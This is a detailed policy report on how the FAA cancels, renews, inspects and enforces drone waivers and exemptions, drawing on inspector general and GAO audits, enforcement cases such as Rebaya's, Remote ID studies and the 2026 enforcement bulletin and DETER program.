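The front page of the certificate makes the waiver "subject to cancellation at any time upon notice". The next page lists three grounds that apply "as a general rule", which leaves room for others: the holder no longer needs the waiver, someone has abused its provisions, or "unforeseen safety factors develop". The first and third involve no fault by the holder. Breaking any provision is also grounds for cancellation. The certificate provides no notice period and no hearing.

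If people or property are in danger or the holder has broken the terms, Provision 3 lets the FAA cancel or delay particular flights while leaving the waiver in force.

The cancellation wording is older than Part 107. It appears almost word for word in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), an order to air traffic staff that also covers aerobatic displays and parachute jumps over crowds. The current version, the FAA's *Regulatory Waivers and Authorizations*, tells staff to notify the holder immediately, verify and document the reason, and confirm any spoken cancellation in writing. It also says staff "should" cancel on the three grounds, while the certificate says only "may". An air show organizer who loses a waiver loses a weekend's show, but a company that has built its business on one could lose much more, which gives the FAA a reason to hesitate.

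### Why the end date matters

Cancelling a waiver requires someone at the FAA to notice a problem, decide to act and record a reason, but a waiver expires without any action by the agency. The Drone Express waiver ends on June 30, 2027, even if no official has looked at the company since 2025. To continue, the company must apply again and bear the burden of proof again, and the FAA can refuse without proving that it ever broke a condition.

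The holder also bears the consequences of a slow review. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Attention Get Your Waivers Renewed Here* (2020), the FAA required a full new application and risk analysis to renew most waivers, and it automatically rejected requests filed more than 90 days before expiry. If that rule still holds, Drone Express can apply no earlier than April 1, 2027. If the FAA took its target of 90 days, it would answer on the day the waiver expires. Any delay would force Drone Express to stop its out-of-sight flights, even if it had done nothing wrong.

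The length of a waiver's term determines how often the burden of acting returns to the holder. Stallings and Krueger each have terms of about four years, during which the FAA must act if it wants a change. Expiry is also a chance to correct the conditions. Ryent's July 2026 certificate lets experienced pilots train under the waiver or in a simulator, and it requires a check flight only after maintenance or software changes that may appreciably affect how the drone flies. Drone Express keeps the older, stricter wording until it amends or renews its waiver.

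## How does the FAA check that the conditions are kept?

While a waiver is in force, the FAA has no continuous view of the flights made under it. It can ask to look at any time, because a Part 107 pilot must make the drone and its records available on request. Pilots call an unannounced check of this kind a "ramp check", a term from crewed aviation, as Drone Pilot Ground School (2018) explains. But an inspector first has to know that a drone is flying, where, and under whose permission. The FAA gets that information in several ways:

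- **Operators' own reports.** Companies flying under the old section 333 exemptions had to report their flights every month. Waivers such as Drone Express's contain no such duty.
- **Inspections.** Staff at the FAA's district offices can visit an operator or watch a place where drones often fly.
- **Complaints.** Members of the public call the FAA, and licensed operators report unlicensed rivals.
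- **Police reports.** Officers who answer a call about a drone may find the pilot and pass on a name.
- **Pilot sightings.** Airline and private pilots tell air traffic control when they think they have seen a drone.
- **Remote identification.** Most drones must now broadcast a signal that nearby receivers can pick up.

Some of these sources are much more useful than others. For an audit published in October 2019, GAO interviewed inspectors at 11 of the 78 district offices. Those at seven offices said police reports were the most useful, mainly because they usually identify the operator, and an investigation can't continue without a name. Inspectors at one office received reports of sightings from air traffic control every day and did not try to investigate them. Pilots and others reported more than 6,000 sightings between 2014 and 2018, according to GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*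 (2018), but the FAA could not confirm that most of them involved a drone.

Police could only partly substitute for inspectors. Nine of the 11 police agencies GAO interviewed said their officers did not always know how to respond to a drone or what to tell the FAA. About 15 FAA agents handled relations with roughly 20,000 police agencies. Only those agents could look up a drone's owner in the registration database, so an inspector who found a registration number had to ask one of them for the owner's name.

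### The unread reports

The 2016 DOT OIG audit that found the weak checks behind the template approvals also examined what the FAA did after approval. The auditors worked from October 2015 to October 2016 and met staff from four of the then 77 district offices. They chose Van Nuys, Long Beach, New York and South Florida for their high drone activity. Four offices cannot represent the whole country, but offices that saw fewer drones are unlikely to have known more about them.

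Local FAA inspectors mostly did not know who was flying in their area, and headquarters did not notify them when it approved an operator. The address on file was little help in locating flights. Some addresses were law offices, and an operator could fly in many places. One flew at 12 locations in six states within a month.

Film companies were an exception because they had to send the local office a plan before each shoot. The office could reject a plan for a crewed aircraft, but no one had to review a drone operator's plan. Advance notice still let inspectors object before a flight. When one office learned that a company was planning a shoot that its exemption did not allow, it told the company not to proceed. The company went ahead anyway, and the FAA took enforcement action.

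Other exemption holders reported their flights afterward, in monthly reports that listed the aircraft, the location and any incidents. This was much of the information the inspectors lacked, but the reports went to the FAA's air traffic organization. The inspectors work for a separate branch, Flight Standards, which received the reports only if it asked for them. For four months, one operator's reports showed that it was flying at night, which its exemption forbade, and using a drone without a registration number, but nobody acted on them. A regional inspector discovered the flights only after requesting the reports in response to a complaint.

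This operator had given the FAA evidence of its own violations, which suggests that it did not know it was breaking the rules. Anyone could have spotted the problem by checking the reports against the conditions, without technical skill. A reporting duty in Drone Express's waiver would therefore do little good unless the FAA also assigned someone to read the reports.

The inspectors had little preparation for the work. As of April 2016, they had two online courses on drones. The newer one dated from January 2014, eight months before the FAA granted its first exemption to a commercial drone operator.

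### The FAA's reply

The auditors made six recommendations, including regular inspections of commercial drone operators and a plan for directing inspectors to the riskiest ones. The FAA agreed with all six and asked the auditors to close four immediately. It said it already had a process for periodic inspections, and that its oversight plan for crewed aircraft also applied to drones, so it did not need a separate one.

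Some FAA officials had compared drones with private flying, which the agency also oversees lightly. The auditors pointed out that private aircraft get an annual inspection, usually show up on radar and use known airports, whereas small drones get no annual inspection, do not appear on the FAA's radar and can take off from almost anywhere. The FAA also had not explained how inspectors would choose which drone operators to visit, or how often. The auditors could not tell whether it meant to follow its plan for private aircraft or the much stricter one for airlines.

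The low risk of small drones gave the FAA a better argument for requiring little surveillance. Fox Rothschild's *UAS The FAA Tightens the Screws* (2019) quotes the agency as citing a "lack of demonstrable risk" compared with crewed aircraft. GAO reported in 2019 that small drones had caused no deaths and very few injuries since Part 107 came out. The FAA had about 4,200 inspectors and technicians for all of aviation, and it is reasonable to send them first to aircraft that carry passengers.

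But that argument depends on operators keeping to their conditions. The auditors accepted that small drones might pose little risk when flown within the limits of their exemptions, but the FAA was not checking whether operators stayed within them. The argument is also weaker for waivers than for ordinary flights, because a waiver allows something that the general rule prohibits for safety reasons.

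### How few operators the FAA inspected

The DOT Inspector General's 2018 audit covered the oversight of waiver holders as well as approvals. Its fieldwork ran from May 2017 to September 2018, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018). By then the FAA had written guidance for planning annual inspections, but the audit found that few operators had been inspected for compliance with the rules and the terms of their waivers. The audit summary does not give a number.

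They also found that inspectors had limited access to detailed data on operators, past inspections and risk. They concluded that the FAA had no assurance that operators were complying, and that it was losing information it could have used to write better rules. That loss matters for an agency that relies on "crawl-walk-run", because a good safety record does not show that a condition works if nobody checks whether operators keep it. The FAA accepted seven of the eight recommendations in full and one in part.

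For its 2019 audit, GAO interviewed inspectors at 11 FAA offices. Inspectors at six of them had done limited or unplanned surveillance of drones, such as going to a hot air balloon festival where people might fly them. The other five offices had done none. GAO chose some offices with the most drone violations and some with the fewest, so the sample was not random, but it was broader than the Inspector General's sample of four. One office explained that it rarely knew in advance when or where a drone would fly. The air traffic organization had some of that information, as the Inspector General had noted in 2018, but inspectors still could not readily get it two years after the unread reports.

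The FAA's records were also hard to learn from. Inspectors logged their work in a database designed to track their own activities, and it had no field for aircraft type or the reason for a violation. When officials wanted to know why drone operators broke the rules, they had to read a few hundred entries by hand. They found that most operators had done so unknowingly, and took this as support for the FAA's policy of educating operators before punishing them. But they had read only cases in which someone had identified the operator. Pilots who break the rules on purpose have a reason to stay hidden, so the sample probably overstated the share of unknowing violations.

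### What leads to an inspection

The FAA introduced its first required site visits for drones in February 2019, in FAA's *N 8900.504* (2019), a notice to district offices. This was a partial retreat from its position in 2016 that the plan for crewed aircraft was enough. It revised the requirements that November. Under FAA's *Extended Unmanned Aircraft Systems Oversight* (2019), a district office had to make a visit in three situations:

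- after every five "actionable" investigations in the controlled airspace around airports with control towers, or every ten in any airspace
- for every ten drone sightings near a particular airport in a quarter
- when it was supporting enforcement against a drone that had interfered with firefighting, police or emergency work

An investigation counted as actionable if it offered something to follow up, such as a registration number or a pattern of times and places.

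The notice also listed what inspectors should record: where they stood and for how long, the class of airspace, what they saw, the pilot's name, any waiver or exemption the operator held, the rule broken, the hazard, the root cause and the action taken. In the FAA's example, an inspector watches from 2:30 to 3:30 p.m. If no drone appears, the inspector records that too.

This system sends inspectors to places where someone has already noticed a problem, which suits careless flying near airports but does much less to enforce waiver conditions. The power line company from the earlier example works over farmland far from any airport. It could use too few observers for the whole term of its waiver without setting off any of the three triggers, because nobody would be there to report it. Inspectors who wanted to target a particular operator had to ask headquarters whether it held a waiver. The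 FAA was still working to load waiver data into the system inspectors use to plan their inspections.

### How the auditors closed their recommendations

The DOT Inspector General lists all six of its 2016 recommendations as closed. Those on guidance and training closed in March 2017. The one on coordinating the FAA's drone databases closed in June 2019, about 15 months later than the FAA had promised. The remaining three, on periodic inspections, a risk-based plan and sharing data with district offices, closed on August 28, 2019.

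The list gives no reasons for the closures. The evidence for the last three was most likely *Order 1800.56T*, the FAA's annual inspection program, which included the new drone visits. The agency issued it on July 31, 2019, four weeks before the Inspector General closed the recommendations. If so, the closures show that the FAA had written a procedure, but not that inspectors were finding out whether operators kept their conditions. The recommendation on sharing data is the clearest example. GAO reported that in July 2019 inspectors still could not open the registration database, and the November notice shows that they could not yet look up waivers directly.

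GAO was more explicit about its evidence when it closed its 2018 recommendation that the FAA follow its own principles for managing drone risks, which include monitoring whether safeguards work. GAO closed the recommendation in 2020, after confirming that the FAA had adopted a policy under which managers review staff decisions on waivers and exemptions. The FAA had tried the policy on several applications. This is good evidence of a more consistent approval process, but not of what holders do after approval.

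### The inspection program today

The FAA publishes an order each year on how many inspections its district offices should make. The order for the year to September 2026, *National Flight Standards Work Program Guidelines (NPG)* (2025), set a minimum number for many small operators of crewed aircraft but not for drones.

| Type of operator | Minimum inspection for the year |
|---|---|
| Parachute operators | Every operator |
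| Banner towing | Two inspections of every operator |
| Air tours | Half of operators |
| Crewed agricultural aircraft | One in five operators |
| Helicopters carrying external loads | One in ten operators |
| Drones | No fixed share; each office decides from risk measures, investigations and quarterly sighting reports |

Inspecting a fixed share of operators would be expensive. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts over 2,000 agricultural drone operators alone, so inspecting one in five would take about 400 visits a year. The same inspection order includes a cheaper model for organizations whose exemptions let private pilots be reimbursed for certain costs when they fly patients for charity. Headquarters gives each district office a list of these organizations. Inspectors check them against the conditions of their exemptions and report any violation so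 that headquarters can consider withdrawing the exemption. The FAA could do the same for BVLOS waivers, which number only in the hundreds.

The order also asks offices to do at least 10 percent of their surveillance outside normal working hours. Up to 90 percent can therefore take place during working hours, when an operator limited to daylight, such as Drone Express, is least likely to be breaking that condition.

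The FAA's *National Flight Standards Work Program Guidelines (NPG)* (2026), which took effect in October 2026, can now be opened only from the agency's internal network, so operators and the public cannot see whether it sets a minimum for drones.

Responsibility for drones is also divided. The Emerging Technologies Division, created in September 2023, handles waivers and exemptions and oversees drone companies that hold operating certificates, such as delivery carriers and crop sprayers. District offices still oversee Part 107 flights, according to the FAA's *Certification and Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility Aircraft* (2026). One part of the FAA would therefore inspect DEXA's paid deliveries and another its flights under the waiver. The staff who check that a waiver's conditions are kept did not write them. Delivery carriers probably get closer attention under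 this arrangement, and the FAA has had separate guidance for inspecting them since 2019.

### What inspectors found at a training session

An April 2024 case shows how much inspectors can learn from a visit. A company that sold agricultural drones held an exemption to fly drones of 55 pounds or more, and its website advertised a two-day training course for $999. Inspectors went to the session on April 8 and to the company's office the next day. Rupprecht Law, which does not name the company, quotes at length from the FAA's decision.

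In the field, the inspectors asked the pilot what authority he was flying under and whether his observers had the required training. They also asked for the exemption, his pilot certificate, the drone's registration, the operating documents and a preflight checklist, none of which he could produce. At the office the next day, the company found the exemption and the operating documents, and the pilot had a letter from the FAA, dated that day, confirming his certificate. But the company had no proof of registration and no records of past preflight checks, training or maintenance.

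The FAA's decision goes through the broken conditions one by one. It quotes each condition, describes what the inspectors saw or asked for, and explains why the facts fall short of it:

| What the exemption required | What the FAA recorded |
|---|---|
| A trained visual observer | The pilot called everyone present his observers but could not show that any had been trained |
| Training flights for the company's own employees only | The people attending were paying customers |
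| Documents at the control station | The pilot had none of those the inspectors asked for |
| 500 feet from uninvolved people, and never under 100 feet from vehicles | The drone flew within 100 feet of a farmer working the same field in a tractor |
| Use by the named holder only | The company's page for spraying services sent customers to another company |

A further condition made the company responsible for its pilot's compliance, so the FAA counted the pilot's violations against the company as well.

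The drone had no registration number on it either. The pilot said the marking must have fallen off, and a company representative said an application for a number was already in the mail. The application the FAA received was dated April 11, two days after the office visit. The inspectors could check the representative's claim because the FAA runs the registry. They would have had much more trouble disproving a maintenance log filled in the night before.

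The FAA withdrew the exemption on July 5, 88 days after the first visit, and refused the company's request to amend it. Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, stresses that these were allegations that the company could still challenge in court. He also warns drone sellers that competitors read their advertisements and may report them. He does not say how the FAA learned of this session.

Whoever tipped off the FAA, inspectors learned from the website when and where to go, which they usually don't know. The website also provided evidence of two of the violations, the paid training and the link to another company. Inspectors could see the most dangerous violation, the unsafe distance from the tractor, only because they were in the field, as nothing in the company's files would have shown it.

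### What remote identification can show

Remote identification, or Remote ID, lets the FAA observe flights without sending an inspector, because anyone with a suitable receiver can record the drone's broadcast.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study funded by the FAA, provides the best evidence on what such records contain. Researchers from three universities placed receivers near airports, mainly in Indiana and Florida, and recorded more than 5,000 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. From the signals they could work out each drone's height, speed, flight time and distance from its operator. Most flights were in daylight and calm weather. Some drones flew above the 400-foot limit, and others flew close to airports and homes. One set of signals showed a drone's path into the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

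The signal alone was usually not enough to establish a violation. A drone above 400 feet may be flying legally beside a tall building, so the researchers compared some flights with the heights of nearby structures. They used weather data to find flights in poor visibility, and records of airspace approvals to judge flights near airports. An inspector checking a waiver holder would also need the waiver, because the FAA may have permitted a flight that breaks the general rule.

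With that information, Remote ID could help check limits such as Drone Express's daylight rule and maximum height. It might well have exposed the night flights in the 2016 audit. It cannot show what the crew did on the ground, such as whether they watched the detection display.

The larger problem is coverage, because the signal is a local broadcast and a flight leaves no outside record unless a receiver is in range. The ASSURE researchers reported that range limited their data and that they had restricted access to the largest airports. Waiver flights along pipelines and power lines are among the least likely to pass a receiver. The method also misses drones that do not broadcast, so the researchers could not measure how many operators ignore the Remote ID rule itself. Because most flights are short, police or inspectors who pick up a signal have little time to reach the pilot.

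The study covered drone traffic in general, so it does not give a rate at which waiver holders break their conditions. In a more recent bulletin, quoted by the National Agricultural Aviation Association, the FAA reports a "proliferation" of violations that show a lack of care or judgment among certified drone pilots, but the bulletin does not give that rate either. The increase could reflect worse flying, more drones or better detection. The FAA cannot easily tell these apart because it has never regularly inspected a representative sample of operators.

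The study also raises the concern that DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones it detected, has removed the software barrier that kept its drones out of protected airspace whether or not anyone was watching. Without that barrier, the FAA depends more on pilots to respect the limits and on receivers to record when they do not.

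## How can the FAA withdraw a permission, and how often has it done so?

When the FAA learns that an operator has broken a rule or a waiver condition, it can send a letter, impose a fine, suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate, or cancel the waiver. These responses differ in what the FAA has to prove, how long they take and where the operator can appeal. Legally, a waiver is the easiest permission to withdraw. But nearly all the published figures cover letters, fines and pilot certificates, so it is unclear how often the FAA has cancelled waivers.

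### The available tools

Take again the Drone Express pilot who flies out of sight after sunset, in breach of the company's waiver. The FAA could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Legal basis | What the FAA must show | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning notice or letter of correction | Section 13.11 of the aviation regulations | An apparent violation | No waiting period | None, since it is not a formal finding |
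| Fine | Part 13 of the regulations | A violation | 30 days to answer; often about a year in all | A judge, then further appeals |
| Suspending or revoking a pilot certificate | Title 49, section 44709 | That safety and the public interest require it | 15 days to answer; often about six months in all | The NTSB |
| Emergency order against a certificate | The same statute | Also that safety requires immediate effect | Immediate | The NTSB, within 10 days |
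| Cancelling a waiver | The waiver's own terms | A documented reason, which need not be a violation | On notice | Not the NTSB |

In a warning notice, the FAA sets out the facts and tells the operator that they may amount to a violation. In a letter of correction, it records the steps the operator has taken or agreed to take to correct the problem. If the operator does not follow through, the FAA can take legal action, according to the eCFR's *Investigative and Enforcement Procedures*.

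The FAA begins the process of fining an operator by sending a notice of the charges and the proposed amount. The operator can pay, argue for less, ask to meet informally with an FAA lawyer, or request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The FAA can impose a fine by itself only up to $50,000 against an individual or small business, or $400,000 against a larger company. Above those limits, it must settle with the operator or ask the Justice Department to sue. The maximum fine for a single violation is $75,000, so one serious violation by an individual can exceed the FAA's limit.

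The FAA normally sends a notice before it suspends or revokes a pilot certificate. The pilot can then surrender the certificate, answer the charges, ask for a meeting, or request a formal order and appeal it to the NTSB. An appeal generally delays the order until an NTSB judge has heard the case. The board can reverse the order if it finds that safety and the public interest do not require it, or it can replace a suspension or revocation with a fine (OpenJurist, *49 USC 44709*).

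A fixed-term suspension is a punishment, and the pilot gets the certificate back when it ends. The FAA revokes a certificate when it considers the pilot unqualified, and the pilot can usually apply for a new one after a year.

An emergency order removes the delay by requiring the pilot to hand over the certificate before a judge decides whether to return it, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The pilot can ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency, except in a few situations such as revocations for drug trafficking by aircraft.

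The FAA can cancel a waiver at any time upon notice, without any of these procedures. Exemptions give it a similar power. One exemption, for filming and surveying with a DJI Phantom 3, makes any breach of its conditions grounds for "immediate suspension or rescission".

### Why a waiver holder cannot appeal to the NTSB

Whether someone can appeal to the NTSB depends on the kind of document the FAA is taking away. eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board* covers seven kinds, including pilot certificates, air carrier certificates and approvals of an aircraft's design and airworthiness. It does not include waivers or exemptions, even though the FAA calls a waiver a "Certificate of Waiver".

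DEXA, for example, could appeal to the NTSB if the FAA revoked its air carrier certificate, but not if the FAA cancelled its waiver. It could ask the FAA to reconsider, apply for a new waiver or go to court. A lawsuit would not by itself put the old waiver back in force, so the company would have to stop its out-of-sight flights while the case was pending.

There is a reasonable case for treating waivers and pilot certificates differently. A waiver is an exception to a safety rule, and a company that loses one can still fly under Part 107, whereas a pilot who loses a certificate can't legally do the job. But the party with the most to lose doesn't always get the NTSB appeal. A company can replace a pilot whose certificate the FAA has suspended, while a pipeline inspection business that depends on out-of-sight flights may be unable to replace its waiver.

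The weaker protection also makes cancellation faster. If a company's detection system turns out to have a fault, the FAA can stop the flights without first proving that the company did anything wrong. The FAA could keep this speed and still give the company a hearing soon after the cancellation, as the FAA and the NTSB already do under the emergency procedure for pilots. It would lose the speed if the company had a right to keep flying until a judge had heard the case.

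### The Rebaya case

The FAA has sometimes taken action against the pilot when the operator broke the conditions of a permission. Ralph Rebaya, a Californian with a private pilot certificate, filmed with drones through his company, Heli Watch, under an exemption. According to AVweb's *Certificate Pulled For Drone Operation*, the FAA accused him of breaking about 20 of the exemption's conditions during a job in Studio City, Los Angeles. It alleged that he had flown close to people and in controlled airspace near Bob Hope Airport. It also said that he kept flying after an inspector, who had already refused to permit the flights, caught him and told him to stop.

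On June 1, 2016, more than six months after the flights, the FAA revoked Rebaya's pilot certificate by emergency order. It said the violations were serious enough to show that he lacked the care, judgment and responsibility a pilot needs. Ignoring an inspector on the spot is evidence of how someone will behave next time, but the FAA had that evidence the day it happened. If Rebaya was too dangerous to fly during an appeal, it is hard to see why the FAA waited so long to revoke his certificate. The main practical effect of calling the case an emergency was that he lost his certificate before the hearing.

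Rebaya appealed to the NTSB. He argued that the official who signed the order lacked the authority to, and that the punishment was too harsh because the FAA was enforcing unfinished and ambiguous rules inconsistently. He also accused the agency of using him to send a message to other drone operators.

It is unclear how the appeal ended. *An Analysis of Federal Aviation Administration Enforcement Actions Against sUAS Operators* (Simoneau, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) does not list his revocation among the certificate actions it compiles from FAA records. The judge may have overturned the revocation, the two sides may have settled, or the records may have been incomplete.

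AVweb does not mention any action against Heli Watch's exemption. Withdrawing it would have stopped the company's commercial drone flights without giving Rebaya an NTSB appeal. Revoking his certificate gave him the right to appeal, but it also took away his right to fly conventional aircraft. The company could presumably still have hired another licensed pilot and continued under the exemption.

The FAA had punished a drone flight in a similar way the year before. David Quinones, a commercial pilot, flew a camera drone near a hot dog eating contest at Coney Island on July 4, 2015. Vice's *The FAA Revoked an Airplane Pilot’s License for Flying a Drone* (2016) reported that the FAA suspended his certificate for three months, though its headline wrongly called this a revocation. New York City also gave him a ticket, which it later threw out. Quinones did not contest the suspension because he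 had no money for a lawyer and did not know what might happen if he fought it. A right of appeal protects an operator in that position much less than it appears to.

### How often the FAA has acted

For years the FAA usually responded to suspected drone violations with a letter. By April 2016 it had sent at least 625 education letters and started 30 enforcement actions, according to the 2016 DOT OIG audit. It had closed 18 of the 30 and collected $22,805 in fines, less than $1,300 per closed case. Pilots and others reported more than 1,100 drone sightings and incidents in 2015.

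This is partly because the FAA often could not identify the operator and because it had chosen to educate operators before punishing them. In guidance from August 2015, it told inspectors to consider formal punishment only if an operator was still deliberately breaking the rules after the inspectors had tried education.

The auditors found that the FAA also took this approach with operators who already held a permission. One exemption holder flew a mile from a major airport, although his exemption required him to stay five nautical miles away unless he had a formal agreement. He told the FAA that he had not read and understood the document. The FAA sent him a warning letter, which was lenient given that his permission depended on those conditions.

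The most detailed figures for the following years come from Simoneau and colleagues, who obtained 505 pages of FAA documents through a freedom of information request and found 62 usable cases against individuals from 2012 to 2020. Fifty-five involved only a fine, five only a suspension or revocation, and one both. The FAA withdrew the remaining case.

The fines took a median of 337 days from the flight to the final order, and one took more than three years. The five certificate cases took a median of 167 days, though five cases are too few to show much about what is typical. The FAA proposed an average of $1,068 per violation and settled for an average of $498.

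In these cases, the FAA made 317 charges under Part 107, most often for flying without the right certificate, careless flying and failing to register. None was under section 107.200, which requires waiver holders to follow their waivers' conditions. The FAA may still have punished waiver holders, because it can charge a broken condition as a breach of the waived rule, and 11 of the charges were under the line-of-sight rule, which can be waived. The study also left out three cases against organizations, which hold many of the waivers. Still, if the FAA had regularly enforced waiver conditions, nine years of cases would probably include at least one charge under section 107.200.

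The latest figures are also small. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025. The largest was for a flight near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The FAA also announced action against the certificates of eight remote pilots in 2025. Simoneau and colleagues put the number of licensed remote pilots at more than 330,000 in 2023, so the FAA suspended or revoked the certificates of no more than about one in 40,000.

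The FAA described four of the eight cases. Only one of those four, the Orlando light show, clearly involved a waiver, and the FAA suspended the pilot's certificate afterward. The others included a drone that became entangled with a paraglider and a flight over the crowd at an NFL game in Baltimore.

The numbers may be this low because nearly all licensed pilots followed the rules, or because the FAA rarely found out when they didn't. The second explanation is at least as likely, given how few inspections the FAA has on record.

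### Operators with nothing to withdraw

DroneXL reported that every operator in the FAA's 2026 announcement of fines lacked a Part 107 certificate and had not registered the drone. The article gives evidence of this for only four of the 18 cases, the same four that the FAA described. The FAA's announcement does not say whether any of the fined operators had a certificate.

The claim may well be true of the other 14. The FAA generally fines people who have no certificate, since it has nothing to suspend. A list of fines will therefore include many such people, so this one cannot show that unlicensed operators cause most of the violations.

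The FAA penalized two flights near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, in different ways. In January 2025 an unlicensed operator flew in the restricted airspace there, and the FAA fined the operator $20,371. In September a licensed pilot flew there at night to film the property, and the FAA revoked the pilot's certificate by emergency order. A pilot who loses a certificate this way can usually apply again after a year, although DroneXL describes the revocation as the permanent end of the pilot's career.

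A regulator that relies on withdrawing permission can punish only people who asked for it in the first place. Anyone can buy a drone and fly it, and revoking a certificate does nothing about someone who never had one. To stop that person, the FAA has to find out who they are, prove the violation and collect a fine. It has done this in a few prominent cases, all of them slow:

- Raphael Pirker flew over the University of Virginia in 2011 to film a promotional video and challenged the FAA's authority over drones. In November 2014 the NTSB ruled that the FAA could regulate them as aircraft, Fortune (2015) reported. Pirker then settled a $10,000 fine for $1,100 without admitting guilt, according to Insurance Journal (2015).
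- SkyPan, an aerial photography company, allegedly flew over New York and Chicago without authorization between 2012 and 2014. It appears to be the operator in the Inspector General's audit that faced a proposed fine of $1.9 million after three years of investigation. The company settled in January 2017, according to Vanian (2017).
- Gorge Drones, of Stevenson, Washington, allegedly spread fertilizer by drone 15 times in March and April 2025 without the certificate that crop-spraying operators need. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a fine of $289,215.

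The proposed fine against Gorge Drones works out to about $19,000 a flight, far more than the individuals in the 2012–2020 cases paid. It is still only a proposal. If the company counts as a small business, the full fine is well over what the FAA can impose without going to court.

Nobody knows how many people fly without the permission they need. Simoneau and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Huang and colleagues in which 85 percent of commercial drone pilots and 53 percent of recreational pilots reported complying with the registration rule. The true shares may be lower, because the survey covers only people willing to answer questions about following the rules.

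This gives people a reason not to get licensed. A licensed pilot who breaks a rule can lose a livelihood, and the FAA already has the pilot's name and address, while someone who never applied is harder to find and risks only a fine. Rupprecht, the aviation lawyer, made a related objection in 2016, when anyone flying under an exemption needed a certificate for conventional aircraft. He argued that the most experienced pilots would avoid drones for fear of losing that certificate, leaving less knowledgeable people to fly them. The objection is weaker today because Part 107 has its own certificate, which is inexpensive to get. But under current policy the FAA may still revoke a pilot's other certificates along with the drone one.

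### The 2026 enforcement policy

On January 21, 2026, the FAA largely gave up its preference for educating drone operators over taking legal action against them. A bulletin added to its enforcement order that day requires legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. Before then, inspectors could settle a case informally if the operator had been careless but was willing and able to comply. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2026) that most drone violations no longer qualify for informal settlement. The change carried out a June 2025 executive order that called for full enforcement against flights of these three kinds.

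According to Zoldi's *Hammer and Nails* (2026), the bulletin requires inspectors to send any qualifying case to the FAA's lawyers. An office can decline to refer a case only if its director gives a justification and both the director and the Chief Counsel approve. The bulletin also defines the three situations broadly. Endangering the public includes flying out of sight in violation of the line-of-sight rule, and violating airspace restrictions includes flying without Remote ID.

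This affects waiver holders because breaking a waiver's conditions can mean breaking the waived rule. Under the old approach, the FAA might have settled the sunset flight case with a conversation and some training. Now an inspector who concludes that the pilot violated the line-of-sight rule must refer the case unless senior officials agree otherwise.

Under the FAA's new bulletin, licensed pilots whose conduct shows a lack of care, judgment or responsibility will generally face both revocation and a fine. The FAA had followed the same policy since 2021 for remote pilots who broke Part 107, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026). The bulletin extends tougher enforcement to drone flights under other rules, such as delivery and crop spraying.

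The bulletin does not give the FAA more inspectors. Jennifer Ambrose, a former FAA lawyer whom Zoldi quotes, expects the bulletin's effect to depend largely on whether the agency has the resources to follow up. The policy changes what happens after an inspector has found an operator, the stage the FAA already handled best. It could discourage some operators from reporting their own mistakes, since a report may now lead to a legal case instead of advice.

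### Quick settlements under DETER

More mandatory cases mean more work for the FAA's lawyers, and in April 2026 the agency created a faster process for minor cases, the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response program (DETER). It offers a reduced penalty to people who admit the violation and give up their right to appeal. The FAA chooses where and when the program applies, starting where it expects many drones.

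The FAA sends the operator a violation notice that states the alleged offense, the reduced fine or suspension, and any corrective steps. An operator who accepts has 10 days from the date of the notice to pay the fine or hand in the certificate, complete the steps, and return a signed form with proof. The notice then becomes a formal finding of violation on the operator's record. An operator who refuses or misses the deadline goes through the ordinary process, in which the FAA may add charges.

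Only individuals can use DETER, with or without a pilot certificate, so it is not available to a corporate waiver holder such as Drone Express. They can use it only once, for a first drone violation. The FAA excludes cases that involve alcohol or drugs, weapons, unrelated crimes, presidential flight restrictions, especially egregious conduct, or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.

This suits simple cases. Someone who flew over a concert and knows it was illegal can pay less and close the case in days, whereas an ordinary fine has typically taken almost a year. The FAA also penalizes the operator while the flight is still recent, which probably deters others more than a larger fine much later.

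DETER is hardest on pilots who have a real defense. In the ordinary process, a pilot facing suspension has 15 days from receipt to answer the notice and can then go on to a hearing. Under DETER, the pilot must decide whether to take the offer, comply and prove compliance within 10 days, and that period starts before the notice arrives. *To DETER, or not to DETER* (2026), by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, questions how the program will ensure that cases are fair and legally sound if it bypasses the usual legal review, and whether the penalties are really "significantly reduced". The FAA's policy does not include a schedule of penalty amounts, so an operator cannot easily tell how good the offer is.

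The FAA still has to identify the operator before it can send the notice. DETER can shorten the months-long process that follows an investigation, but it doesn't help with drones the FAA never traces to an operator.

### What the missing cancellation figures leave open

The FAA publishes the waivers it grants, but it does not appear to publish a list of waivers cancelled for misconduct or safety reasons. Its February 2026 announcement gives the number of fines and actions against pilot certificates, but no figure for waivers. The largest known cancellation, which covered all the night waivers in 2021, was not for misconduct.

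The new enforcement policy may not fill this gap. The FAA says its lawyers begin legal enforcement by proposing a fine, proposing action against a certificate, or issuing an emergency revocation. Cancelling a waiver is a separate decision under the waiver's own terms, so the agency could fully carry out its tougher policy without recording whether an offender kept a waiver.

The FAA took 88 days after its 2024 inspection of the agricultural drone company to withdraw the company's exemption. That is about half the median for the five certificate cases, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the certificate cases are counted from the flight. Even an "immediate" withdrawal can therefore take almost three months when the FAA first documents each broken condition.

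An outsider cannot tell how many waivers the FAA has cancelled because of a violation, how long the cancellations took, or whether the holders soon got new ones. The FAA may also have persuaded some holders to give up their waivers, or let some waivers expire, and neither would look like enforcement.

The FAA may never have cancelled a waiver for misconduct. If so, it might be because holders follow their conditions, because the FAA does not discover when they break them, or because its staff are reluctant to shut down a business over a violation that hurt no one. A public list with the date and reason for each cancellation would show whether the FAA uses this power at all, though not which explanation is right. Publishing it would take little work, since FAA staff are already supposed to document the reason for each cancellation.

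## What happens to the permission after an accident?

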